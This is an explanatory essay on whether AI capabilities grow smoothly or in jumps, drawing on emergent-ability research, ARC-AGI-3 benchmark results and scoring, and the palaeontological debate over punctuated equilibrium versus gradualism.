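# Do AI capabilities advance by genuine jumps or by smooth change hidden by measurement?

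## What a jump is, in a fossil sequence and in an AI benchmark

Researchers who track AI disagree about whether its abilities grow smoothly or in jumps. The answer affects how well anyone can predict the next systems from the present ones. Palaeontologists have argued since 1972 over a similar question about how species change, and both arguments start from records that appear to show jumps.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. The best AI model at launch scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Less than six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same private set of games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

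The fossil example is *Truncorotalia*, a genus of single-celled plankton whose shells collect on the sea floor. Its shells changed form late in the Neogene, a period that ended about 2.6 million years ago. *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia* concludes that this evolution may fit a pattern of long stability broken by rapid pulses of change.

### How the two records are made

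A fossil sequence comes from a stack of rock layers or a core of sea-floor sediment, usually with the oldest material at the bottom. Palaeontologists take samples at intervals, measure a feature of the specimens, such as shell width, and plot each sample's average against the estimated age of its layer. They usually want to read the points as the history of one lineage, so they must also judge that the organisms in each layer descend from those in the layer below.

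Rock layers form at an uneven rate, and erosion removes some of them, so two neighbouring samples can be far apart in time. A drifting trait keeps changing during the missing interval. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* explains that all of this change then appears as a single step between the two samples.

Many lineages show stasis, which means little or no net change over a long period. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, points out that fossil species often have high total rates of evolution but accumulate very little change. For example, a shell that repeatedly widens by a tenth and narrows again over five million years is in stasis by this definition, because the changes cancel out.

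An AI record consists of particular models' scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, called the metric. The metric can be more complex than a count of right answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful human needed for a level by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% of the credit for the level, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels carry more weight than early ones, and unfinished levels get no credit.

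The official ARC-AGI-3 results cover few games and few models. The scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. Each game counts for 1/55 of the total, so the best score at launch, 0.50%, is roughly a quarter of the credit for a single game. A full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the launch table had only four models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the foundation had time to test it on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning-effort setting, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

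A score also differs from a capability, which is what the system can do. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored its 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, the same model scored up to 99.9%.

OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official setup, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already blamed the low score on settings that discarded the model's reasoning. According to the news site The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. Either setup is defensible, but a chart that mixed them would show a jump caused by the change in settings.

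Another measure of language models, the loss, changes much more regularly. These models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the loss measures how badly they predict. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that came next, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one tenth the loss would be 2.30.

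Loss falls as scale grows, where scale means the size of the model or the amount of data and computation used to train it. This regular fall is called a scaling law. In its simplest form, every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor. If one tenfold increase takes the loss from 4.0 to 3.6, the next takes it to 3.24. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this smooth improvement with choppier performance on individual tasks. Much of the dispute about AI is over how to explain that contrast.

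### Discontinuity, steep rise and trend break

People use the word "jump" for at least three different things:

- A discontinuity is a change with no intermediate values, however finely one samples.
- A steep rise is a continuous change that happens within a narrow interval, so finer sampling does turn up values in between.
- A trend break is a departure from what the earlier data predicted, whether or not the change is abrupt.

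A curve can have one of these without the others. The table gives invented percentage scores for models of six sizes on four tests.

| Test | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Kind of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 3.6 | 25 | 75 | 96.4 | 99.6 | Steep rise |
| B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | Trend break |
| C | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Discontinuities |
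| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Discontinuity and trend break |

On test A, the odds of a correct answer multiply by nine from each size to the next. The score rises from 25% at size 3 to 75% at size 4, but the change is continuous, because a model halfway between those sizes would score 50%. A forecaster who had noticed the rule would see no break in the trend. One who drew a straight line through the first two points would expect 6.8% at size 3, find 25%, and announce a break. Whether a trend has broken depends on the method of extrapolation, so a claim that it has broken means little until someone states the prediction that failed.

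Test B has only a trend break. The score rises two points per size up to size 3 and four points per size after that. The curve is never steep, but the score at size 6 is 26%, compared with the 20% the old trend would have given.

Test C looks like the smoothest of the four, but six samples are too few to show whether its score rises in steps. The score could stay at exactly 10% until size 1.5, go straight to 20%, stay there until size 2.5, and so on. All of its growth would then come from discontinuities, yet a straight line would still predict every number in the table.

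Test D is pass-or-fail, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the arithmetic for this kind of test. A hidden score *z* rises gradually with scale *s*, such as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and a model passes whenever *z* exceeds a fixed mark. The reported result goes from 0 to 100% at a single point, even though the hidden score is continuous. Someone who had seen only the first three results would have no reason to expect the fourth.

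We don't know the rule that generates real data, and no finite set of samples can prove a discontinuity, because a finer sample might always find something in between. Intermediate results can, however, be evidence against one. Between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra's result, the foundation tested several other models with its standard harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, below its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. With these scores included, the data no longer show a single leap from under 1% to 62.7%. They still show a steep rise, which broke the trend for anyone who had extrapolated from the first scores.

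The fossil dispute is also mostly about steep rises. Punctuated equilibrium is the theory that most change in form happens in geologically brief episodes when species split. It does not require any offspring to differ sharply from its parents. An episode short enough to fall between two rock layers can still last thousands of generations.

### Scale, training steps and release date

A fossil sequence has one horizontal axis, time, and the difficulty is dating the layers. In debates about AI, people use at least three horizontal axes, often without saying which.

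On the scale axis, researchers compare finished models of different sizes. A much-cited example is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, and the comparison includes none in between, so these three results cannot show whether accuracy jumped or rose steeply but continuously.

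Researchers track change across training steps by testing checkpoints, copies of a single model saved during training. Sudden changes are common in some of these experiments. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) recounts that when transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are trained on algorithmic tasks, the loss can stay flat for a long stretch and then drop. The paper also reports that in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the appearance of a capability varied randomly across training steps. It also varied with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in a run, so two models of the same size can differ in whether they have acquired an ability.

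The release-date axis orders models by when the public gets them. Successive models may differ in scale, training data, training method and developer, so it is hard to tell what caused a change on this axis. Anthropic did not explain Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder considered targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning (training by reward) plausible factors, and added that independent tests suggested narrower gains. The shape of the curve also depends on which models one plots. In ARC Prize's table of results for November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 2.55%. Differences in harness could account for only part of a gap that wide. Charts of progress by date usually show only the record-holders, so they describe the frontier rather than the typical new model.

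A jump on one of these axes may not be a jump on another. Suppose a model's score rises ten points with each step in size, and a developer releases sizes 1, 2 and 3 in January, February and March, then size 6 in April. The scores are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. They jump in April when plotted against release date, even though they rise in a straight line with size.

Averaging over many training runs can have the reverse effect, making sudden learning look gradual. For example, ten runs of the same model with different random seeds might each acquire a skill all at once, the first after 1,000 steps, the second after 2,000, and so on. The share of runs with the skill would rise by ten percentage points every 1,000 steps, which would look like a steady climb on a coarse chart.

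Training steps are the closest of the three axes to a fossil lineage, because each checkpoint descends from the one before. Models listed in order of release may have no such connection. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, come from different companies, so the line between them on a chart of record scores does not represent descent.

### The positions on AI

Researchers' main positions mostly concern how abilities change with scale. Some hold that certain abilities really appear at a threshold of scale. In 2022 a group mostly at Google named these "emergent abilities" and defined them as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a second view, that the underlying performance improves smoothly and the choice of metric makes the improvement look sudden. A third view is that models learn many small skills, each abruptly,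 and that these jumps add up to a smooth curve.

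## The dispute over bursts and steady change in fossil species

Charles Darwin expected species to change by small steps, but fossils seldom showed the steps. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin asked why every layer of rock was not "full of such intermediate links" and conceded that their absence was perhaps the gravest objection to the theory. Darwin answered that the intermediates had existed but were missing from an extremely imperfect geological record.

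Most palaeontologists accepted this explanation for the next century. In 1972 two Americans, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, argued that many of the breaks were real. Prothero wrote in *Punctuated Equilibrium at Twenty* (1992) that their paper helped revive a science with a reputation as a backwater. The paper also started an argument that was still going at the end of the 1990s.

### Why new species should appear abruptly

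Eldredge and Gould, in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), called the traditional view phyletic gradualism. It holds that a whole ancestral population turns slowly and evenly into a new species, across all or most of its range. On this view, a perfect fossil record would contain a long series of finely graded intermediates, so any break in the series must be due to a fault in the record.

They complained that this reasoning made gradualism almost impossible to refute, because a smooth series counted in its favour and a jump counted only as missing rock. They cited a 1970 study in which the author found an apparent jump in *Pelicaria*, a genus of sea snails, and judged that a pause in the build-up of sediment had probably caused it. The author offered no evidence from the rocks for a pause, and remarked only that the other possibility, that a changed form had moved in from a small population nearby,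 could not be entirely excluded. Gradualism also influenced which fossils people chose to study, because a sequence full of breaks looked like poor material for research on evolution.

Eldredge and Gould took their alternative from biologists who worked on living animals. Most of those biologists thought that new species arise by allopatric speciation, in which geography separates one population from the rest. A small group at the edge of the species' range loses contact with the others. It adapts to local conditions, and most of the change in form happens early, while the group is small. Eventually its members can no longer interbreed with the parent species. The new species may then spread, sometimes back into its ancestor's territory.

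A palaeontologist digging in the middle of that territory would find the old species in layer after layer and then, abruptly, the new one. The abrupt switch would mark the new species' arrival from somewhere else, where it had evolved in a small area over a short time. Collectors would therefore rarely find fossils of the change itself.

Missing rock can also produce an abrupt step, so the step alone is weak evidence for either explanation. But the allopatric account also implies that two related species should differ most when the newcomer first appears, with no gradual divergence afterwards. The ancestor's average form should fluctuate without a trend, and specimens from different places should vary more than specimens from different rock layers at one place.

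Stasis is the strongest part of the argument. Gaps in the fossil record can hide intermediates, but if most species were always changing, even scattered samples should differ from one level to the next. In a follow-up paper, *Punctuated equilibria: the tempo and mode of evolution reconsidered* (1977), Gould and Eldredge called for "treating stasis as data". They also wanted palaeontologists to record the pattern for every species in an assemblage, since researchers who publish only the interesting cases will over-report change.

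It was less clear why species should stay the same. A common explanation was that interbreeding between local populations blends away their differences, but some biologists had argued in the 1960s that there is too little interbreeding for that. Eldredge and Gould suggested instead that species resist change through self-regulation in the development of individuals and in the genetics of populations, and that only a small isolated group under strong selection could escape this regulation. Later genetic research did not support the sweeping "genetic revolution" that this escape was supposed to involve, but the fossil pattern could still be real without one.

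In 1972 the two authors admitted that there was little hard evidence for either view and that their own was as much a preconception as gradualism. Five years later they wrote that bursts dominate the history of life and that gradualism had become "an empirical fallacy".

### Trilobite eyes and Bermudan snails

The 1972 paper gave two examples from its authors' own research. Eldredge's was *Phacops rana*, a trilobite that lived in North American seas in the Middle Devonian, more than 380 million years ago. Its eyes had lenses arranged in vertical rows, called files, and adults in any one population usually had the same number of files. The earliest North American populations had 18 files, later ones had 17, and the last had 15.

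In the shallow seas that covered the continent's interior, the trilobites went from 18 files to 17 to 15 without intermediates. A gradualist would connect the three forms and attribute the missing stages to gaps in the rock record. Eldredge compared the interior with the deeper basin along the eastern margin, in what is now New York and the Appalachians. In one early sample from central New York, some trilobites had 18 files, others had a reduced first file, and a few lacked that file altogether. After that, the eastern trilobites had 17 files, while those in the interior still had 18. The 17-file form appeared in the interior only later, when the 18-file populations seem to have died out as the seas withdrew. The drop to 15 files followed a similar course, with another variable population in New York and then a spread too quick for the dating to resolve.

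This is good evidence that the abrupt steps in the interior came from migration. Some animals in the mixed sample had a partly reduced file, so the change also had intermediates. In the terms used for AI benchmarks, the change was a steep rise in the eastern record that looks like a discontinuity in the interior record. But the evidence for each of the two transitions comes from a single variable sample.

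Gould's example was *Poecilozonites bermudensis*, a land snail from the last 300,000 years in Bermuda. The island is small and its alternating sands and red soils are easy to tell apart, so Gould could place specimens accurately in space and time. The main form had an eastern and a western population with different colour bands. Their shells varied in parallel as the climate shifted between glacial and warmer periods, and the two populations did not gradually diverge.

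Other shells in the same deposits looked like overgrown juveniles of the main form, wide and weakly coloured even at full size. Gould concluded that the main form had produced such offshoots four separate times, although a single separate lineage would be a simpler explanation. The best evidence comes from one formation in which the eastern and western offshoots each have the colour bands of their own region. The fourth origin is less certain, because the evidence for it is mostly where and when the shells occur rather than their form.

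The snails also show that a gradual trend can easily appear by accident. The averages of one measurement of the shell opening rise steadily from the oldest to the youngest of the three eastern offshoots, as if each had descended from the last. A second measurement, of how the shell grows, moves in the opposite direction within two of the offshoots. Eldredge and Gould judged that they could not settle the ancestry from either measurement without evidence from geography and rock layers.

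Both examples are limited as evidence about new species because the bursts may have produced only subspecies. The authors themselves say that the parent and daughter forms had probably not become fully isolated genetically.

### The contested field studies

Other palaeontologists soon looked for fossil sequences detailed enough to test the theory. Philip Gingerich studied early Eocene mammals, about 55 to 50 million years old, from the Bighorn Basin in Wyoming. He multiplied the length of each animal's first lower molar by its width, took the logarithm as a guide to body size, and plotted this against the specimen's level in the rock. In *Pelycodus*, an early primate, the teeth grew larger through a series of named species that graded into one another. In *Hyopsodus*, a small relative of hoofed mammals, size drifted up and down and lineages split gradually.

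Gould and Eldredge accepted *Hyopsodus* as one of the stronger cases against them, but they interpreted the same data as an example of species selection. In their view, individual species stay much the same, and a trend appears because some kinds of species survive longer or produce more new species. For instance, if large-toothed species split more often than small-toothed ones, average tooth size in the group rises even though no single species changes. Choosing between the two interpretations depends on which teeth one assigns to the same species, and that can't be determined from the plotted points. Collections from a single basin also can't rule out that larger animals moved in from elsewhere.

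Peter Sheldon's 1987 study of Ordovician trilobites was harder to reinterpret. Sheldon collected about 15,000 specimens from central Wales, covering roughly three million years, and counted the ribs on the tail shield in eight lineages. The average count rose in all eight, though unevenly and with frequent temporary reversals. Earlier specialists had given different species names to the early and late members of several lineages, so anyone relying on the names would have seen one species replace another, although the animals had changed gradually.

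Sheldon's work came close to the design that Gould and Eldredge had asked for, because it followed many lineages through the same rocks. It showed that gradual change could happen in a whole group of animals at once. It could not refute the claim that bursts are more common, because testing a claim about relative frequency requires many such studies. Sheldon later suggested that gradual change is typical of stable environments, while species in fluctuating environments tend to stay the same because only those that tolerate a wide range of conditions survive there. If so, how often palaeontologists find gradual change would depend on which environments their rocks come from.

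The best-known evidence for bursts came from *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans, small animals that build colonies with hard skeletons. Alan Cheetham studied fossils from the Caribbean, mainly from a rock sequence in the Dominican Republic that is about eight to four million years old. He used 46 skeletal features, so the result did not depend on a single trait. Many species lasted for millions of years with little net change, and new ones appeared within the average gap between samples, roughly 160,000 years.

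Cheetham also placed the fossil sequences on a family tree, which let him compare the change within species with the difference between ancestor and descendant species. The differences between species were much larger. Several ancestors lived on beside their descendants, which is evidence that the lineage had split rather than changed as a whole. Jeremy Jackson and Cheetham then found that living bryozoan species defined by their skeletons matched those defined by their genetics, so the fossil species were probably real biological units. The fossil study still sets only an upper limit on the length of the bursts, because a great deal of gradual change could happen in 160,000 years.

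Peter Williamson believed that fossil molluscs from the Lake Turkana basin in Kenya recorded bursts of evolutionary change as they happened. His 1981 study covered about 3,300 shells from 13 lineages of snails and clams. Most lineages changed little for long periods, interrupted by short episodes when several changed together, apparently as the lake shrank. The intermediate forms lasted between 5,000 and 50,000 years and were unusually variable. When the lake rose again, the old forms returned and the new ones disappeared.

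The return of the old shapes is the main reason for doubt. Freshwater molluscs can grow differently shaped shells in different water without any genetic change. A direct effect of the environment would explain why so many lineages changed at the same time and why they changed back. It less obviously explains the thousands of years of intermediates, because individual animals respond to new water within a lifetime, but a slowly changing lake could have produced them.

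Critics also argued that species already living elsewhere might have entered the basin when conditions suited them and left or died out when conditions changed. Such immigration is part of Eldredge and Gould's own explanation of the *Phacops* example, but it is much more damaging to Williamson's case because he claimed to have found the transitions where they happened.

By the late 1990s reviewers had read overlapping sets of these studies and reached opposite conclusions. Some thought the fossils mostly supported punctuated equilibrium, others thought they rarely did, and Douglas Erwin and Robert Anstey, in a 1995 review, found the evidence mixed. The reviewers disagreed partly because the original researchers had described their sequences in words such as "gradual" and "static", which they did not all use in the same way.

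### How many generations fit into a burst

Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change from one generation to the next, had a different objection. Some of them took the talk of sudden change as an attack on their account of evolution. In 1982 Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin replied that established theory could explain the fossil pattern. Ordinary selection on many genes of small effect could produce a burst, and selection against extreme forms, called stabilising selection, could keep a species much the same between bursts.

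A standard equation shows how little selection a burst requires:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *R* is the change in a trait's average in one generation, and *S* is the average among the individuals that reproduce minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that offspring inherit in a way selection can use. Suppose *h*² is 0.4 and the parents exceed the population average by 0.0025 standard deviations, a difference that a field biologist would struggle to detect. The average then moves by 0.001 standard deviations per generation. If selection stays the same for 5,000 generations, the total change is five standard deviations. For human height, which has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, this would be 0.07 millimetres per generation and 35 centimetres in all.

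Those 5,000 generations take 5,000 years in an animal that breeds once a year. Stebbins and Ayala, in *The Evolution of Darwinism* (1985), pointed out that successive layers of rock may be tens of thousands of years apart, so all of this change could happen between one layer and the next. They added that geneticists call a change gradual if it takes 200 generations or more, because that is longer than almost any experiment. A palaeontologist could therefore call an event sudden and a geneticist call it gradual, and both would be right on their own timescale. Even Williamson's shortest transition, which took 5,000 years, would be gradual to a geneticist if the snails bred once a year.

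Eldredge and Gould had little reason to dispute this point. In 1972 they had borrowed the standard account of speciation, and in 1977 they described the bursts as "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". Gould added to the confusion that same year with a popular essay defending an idea separate from punctuated equilibrium, that of "hopeful monsters", organisms in which a single large mutation might start a new kind of body.

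In *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the geneticist Jerry Coyne recalls that most researchers studying evolution within populations were also willing to accept the fossil evidence for uneven rates. They already expected the pace of evolution to vary widely, although they argued over what counted as a big change. Coyne objected to the process that Eldredge and Gould had proposed to explain the bursts.

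The geneticists' reply shows that selection could have produced the bursts, but not what happened in any particular lineage. If such weak selection can transform a species in 5,000 years, it is also more puzzling that so many species show almost no net change in five million. Stabilising selection could explain this stasis, but only if the most favourable form of a trait stays within narrow limits throughout, while climates and competitors change.

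Stebbins and Ayala suggested that some of the stasis might be incomplete. Different parts of an organism evolve at different rates, a pattern called mosaic evolution. The early bird *Archaeopteryx* had modern-looking feathers but a skeleton they described as fully reptilian. A palaeontologist who measures one unchanging trait may miss change in another, especially in soft parts that don't fossilise. This criticism applies more strongly to studies of a single measurement than to Cheetham's study of 46 features.

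### Tempo and mode

Once literal discontinuities were mostly out of the argument, two questions remained. The first is about tempo, or how fast and how evenly a lineage changes. The second is about mode, which here means whether change in form happens when a lineage splits. While he and Gould were finishing the 1977 paper, Eldredge insisted that Gould write "tempo and mode" wherever the draft had only "tempo".

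Writers don't always use the words this way. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, an online guide, uses "mode" for the size of the steps and "tempo" for their speed. It quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that gradualness and rate are independent, so change can proceed by tiny steps and still be fast. Whether the change accompanies the splitting of a lineage is a separate question.

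Jablonski treats punctuated equilibrium and phyletic gradualism as just two cells in a larger grid of possible patterns. A small version of such a grid needs only two rates of change and two kinds of history:

| | The lineage splits | The lineage does not split |
|---|---|---|
| Short bursts between long stable periods | Punctuated equilibrium | Bursts within a single line of descent |
| Slow, steady change | Branches that diverge gradually, as Darwin expected | Phyletic gradualism |

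The top right cell tended to get little attention in the original debate. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had proposed something similar in the 1940s under the name "quantum evolution", a rapid shift of a lineage from one way of life to another. In 1983 Björn Malmgren and colleagues reported a possible case in *Globorotalia*, a genus of plankton, from a core covering about ten million years. Most of the change in shell shape happened within roughly 600,000 years, and they saw no sign that the lineage had split. Such a finding supports Eldredge and Gould's claim about tempo but counts against the one about mode.

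Living species give more reason to keep the two questions apart. Stebbins and Ayala describe an experiment in which the Swedish geneticist Arne Müntzing crossed two species of hemp nettle, a flowering plant. In the second generation, some hybrids with intermediate forms were completely fertile, while others that closely resembled one parent species were sterile. Evidently, the genes that shaped the plants were not the ones that kept the species from interbreeding. Likewise, some fruit fly species in the continental United States look alike but do not interbreed, while some populations in Hawaii can interbreed but look conspicuously different.

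Palaeontologists recognise a new species by its changed form, so every new species they name will seem to have arrived with a change. Stebbins and Ayala warned that using fossils alone to link change to splitting could therefore be circular, even for Gould's snails. Finding that an ancestor survived alongside its descendant, as Cheetham did, shows that a split occurred. But it doesn't reveal splits in which neither branch changed, because palaeontologists would put all those fossils in one species. Without a count of such splits, nobody can say how often splitting brings a burst of change.

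Douglas Futuyma proposed in 1987 that the splitting of species might preserve change without causing it. Local populations adapt all the time, but most of their differences vanish when the populations interbreed with neighbours or die out. A population that can no longer interbreed with its neighbours keeps its differences, and may last long enough to leave fossils. On this account, new forms would enter the fossil record together with new species, as Eldredge and Gould expected, even if evolution were no faster during speciation than at other times.

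## The case that AI abilities appear suddenly

Researchers who think AI abilities appear suddenly accept that a model's loss falls smoothly with scale. They argue that a developer can predict the next model's loss and still not know what the model will be able to do.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called this combination paradoxical and compared it to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than on average over a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model learns to predict, so the model can improve greatly at the task while its average loss barely changes. For example, if one word in 100,000 were the answer to a sum, reducing the loss on those words from 5 to 0 would lower the average loss by only 0.00005.

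### Abilities missing from smaller models

Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which it called emergent. As scale increases, the score stays close to random guessing up to some threshold, then climbs well above that level. Random guessing gives 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and almost 0% when the model has to write the answer. By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, so every emergent ability is also a trend break.

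In most of the examples, a model attempts a task from a few-shot prompt, which contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. The model gets no further training. The tasks include unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

Other examples are techniques that help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Further training on tasks phrased as instructions also helped only at around that size, and it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks.

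Both papers use three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of eight models that OpenAI described in 2020, as an example. The table combines accuracies from Ganguli and colleagues with model sizes and training computation from Wei and colleagues. The 1% figure is from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell.

| Parameters | Arithmetic operations in training | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million to 2.7 billion (five models) | 2.3 × 10²⁰ to 4.8 × 10²¹ | Under 1% |
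| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | About 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80% |

Across the first five models, the number of parameters grows about 22-fold and accuracy never reaches 1%. A forecaster with only those five results would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from. The example therefore shows a break in the trend of accuracy against scale, though not necessarily a discontinuity. Wei and colleagues say the ability begins with the 13-billion-parameter model, where accuracy first rises clearly above zero. The ability to do sums with four or five digits appears only at 175 billion parameters.

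Google's LaMDA family covers a much wider range of sizes. On a similar arithmetic test, its models' scores stayed near zero while training computation increased about 7,000-fold, then rose clearly above zero at 68 billion parameters. Such a long flat stretch is hard to attribute to the developer's choice of which sizes to train.

Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason and proposed trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design, and it beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough even though earlier results gave no sign that it would be.

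The thresholds also depend on how a developer trains the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while two larger models, GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not. PaLM also used less training computation than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design differences as possible reasons. The size at which an ability appears in one model family does not reliably predict the size at which it will appear in another.

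### Breakthrough tasks in BIG-bench

The 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from researchers at many institutions. Its creators wanted to identify sudden improvements without judging each chart by eye. They used two measures, linearity and breakthroughness, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

Breakthroughness divides the total rise in score by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. For example, if five models score 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 50%, the total rise is 49 points and the median step is 1 point, so breakthroughness is 49. If the scores climb from 1% to 50% in four equal steps, it is 4. Linearity divides the total rise by the root mean square of the steps instead. One large step inflates the root mean square, so linearity is about 2 for the first set of scores and 4 for the second.

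Both measures are calculated from reported scores, so the choice of metric can change which tasks count as breakthroughs. They also depend on which model sizes exist. If someone trained several more models between the fourth and fifth in the example, breakthroughness could be much lower for the same underlying curve.

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand instead. Two of them classified all 210 tasks and had to agree on each one they called emergent. They listed 67 tasks as emergent. The ability first appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 of these, and only with PaLM on the other 42. Performance improved smoothly on another 58 tasks, and no model did better than chance on 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because performance had no relation to scale. By this count, abilities appeared suddenly on about a third of the tasks.

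The classification's makers acknowledge that what counts as "near random" is partly a matter of judgement and that some tasks have very few questions. One emergent task, on logical arguments, has only 32, so a model that gets half of them right by luck could easily score nine percentage points higher or lower on a new set.

The type of task did little to predict which curves would jump. Tasks involving analogies, word meanings and social reasoning had some of the highest shares of emergent results. Mathematics had a relatively low share, and several simple arithmetic tests improved smoothly, even though some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

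Wei and colleagues thought tasks that every model still failed were "prime candidates for future emergence". One of these was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on it, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *ARC-AGI-3* credits methods that let a model reason at length before it answers, and reports that models without them still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026. The ability did appear later, as Wei and colleagues had thought it might, but scale alone did not produce it, and a chart of model size would not have shown when it would appear.

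### Why a real threshold is plausible

Some critics attribute these jumps to the metric, and some defenders reply that abilities appear when a model's loss reaches a particular level. Whichever side is right, the way models compute gives us reasons to expect some thresholds.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem whose steps each depend on the last may need a network with at least about as many layers as the problem has steps. A transformer passes information through its layers once for each word or word fragment it produces. If a calculation has ten dependent steps and a network has room for only six, the network can't finish it in one pass, however well it performs the first six. A model that writes down intermediate results can spread the work over many passes, which would partly explain why chain-of-thought prompting helps.

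"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also suggests that a model needs enough parameters to store the facts that a quiz tests. This requirement seems less likely to produce a jump, because a slightly larger model could store a few more facts and answer a few more questions.

An internal procedure may also be almost useless until it is complete. Suppose a model adds each column of a sum perfectly but never carries. It gets a three-digit sum right only if the units and the tens each add up to less than ten. With random digits, each of those columns has a 55% chance of staying below ten, so the model gets about 30% of the sums right. Once it learns to carry, it gets them all right. With five-digit sums, four columns have to stay below ten, so the model gets only about 9% right before it learns to carry. Learning the missing step therefore produces a bigger jump on longer problems.

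Tasks that need several skills can behave in the same way. To win an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model has to explore, work out the rules, recognise the goal and plan its moves. If it can do everything except recognise the goal, it may score little better than a model with none of these skills. Suppose the first three skills appear at model sizes 1, 2 and 3 and the fourth at size 5. The score then stays near zero through size 4, even though a model of that size has three of the four skills, and jumps at size 5.

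If that explanation is right, separate tests of the skills should show progress before tests of the full task do. Wei and colleagues proposed building an artificial task out of simpler ones and tracking performance on each simpler task as models grow. They admitted that few compelling explanations existed for the examples they had collected. The arguments about layers, missing steps and missing skills explain how a threshold could arise, but not what caused one in GPT-3 or any other particular model.

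### Rapid gains in 2026

More recent evidence for sudden change mostly compares successive releases rather than models of different sizes. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the frontier models of March 2026 all scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September with the same standard harness. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% the same month.

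ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a "step-function change", but the intermediate scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest a steep rise across release dates rather than a discontinuity. Astra's own score also varied with how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium and 54.8% at high. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so more reasoning didn't always raise the score. These settings aren't stages in the model's development, but the range of scores shows that the benchmark can register partial success.

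The games also produced a trend break in the strict sense, because the results contradicted a stated expectation. Before the launch, the foundation expected that even a model able to solve the games would need many more moves than a person. Instead, once a frontier model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a human. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This is what one would expect if understanding a game depends on putting several pieces together, but the foundation did not test that explanation directly.

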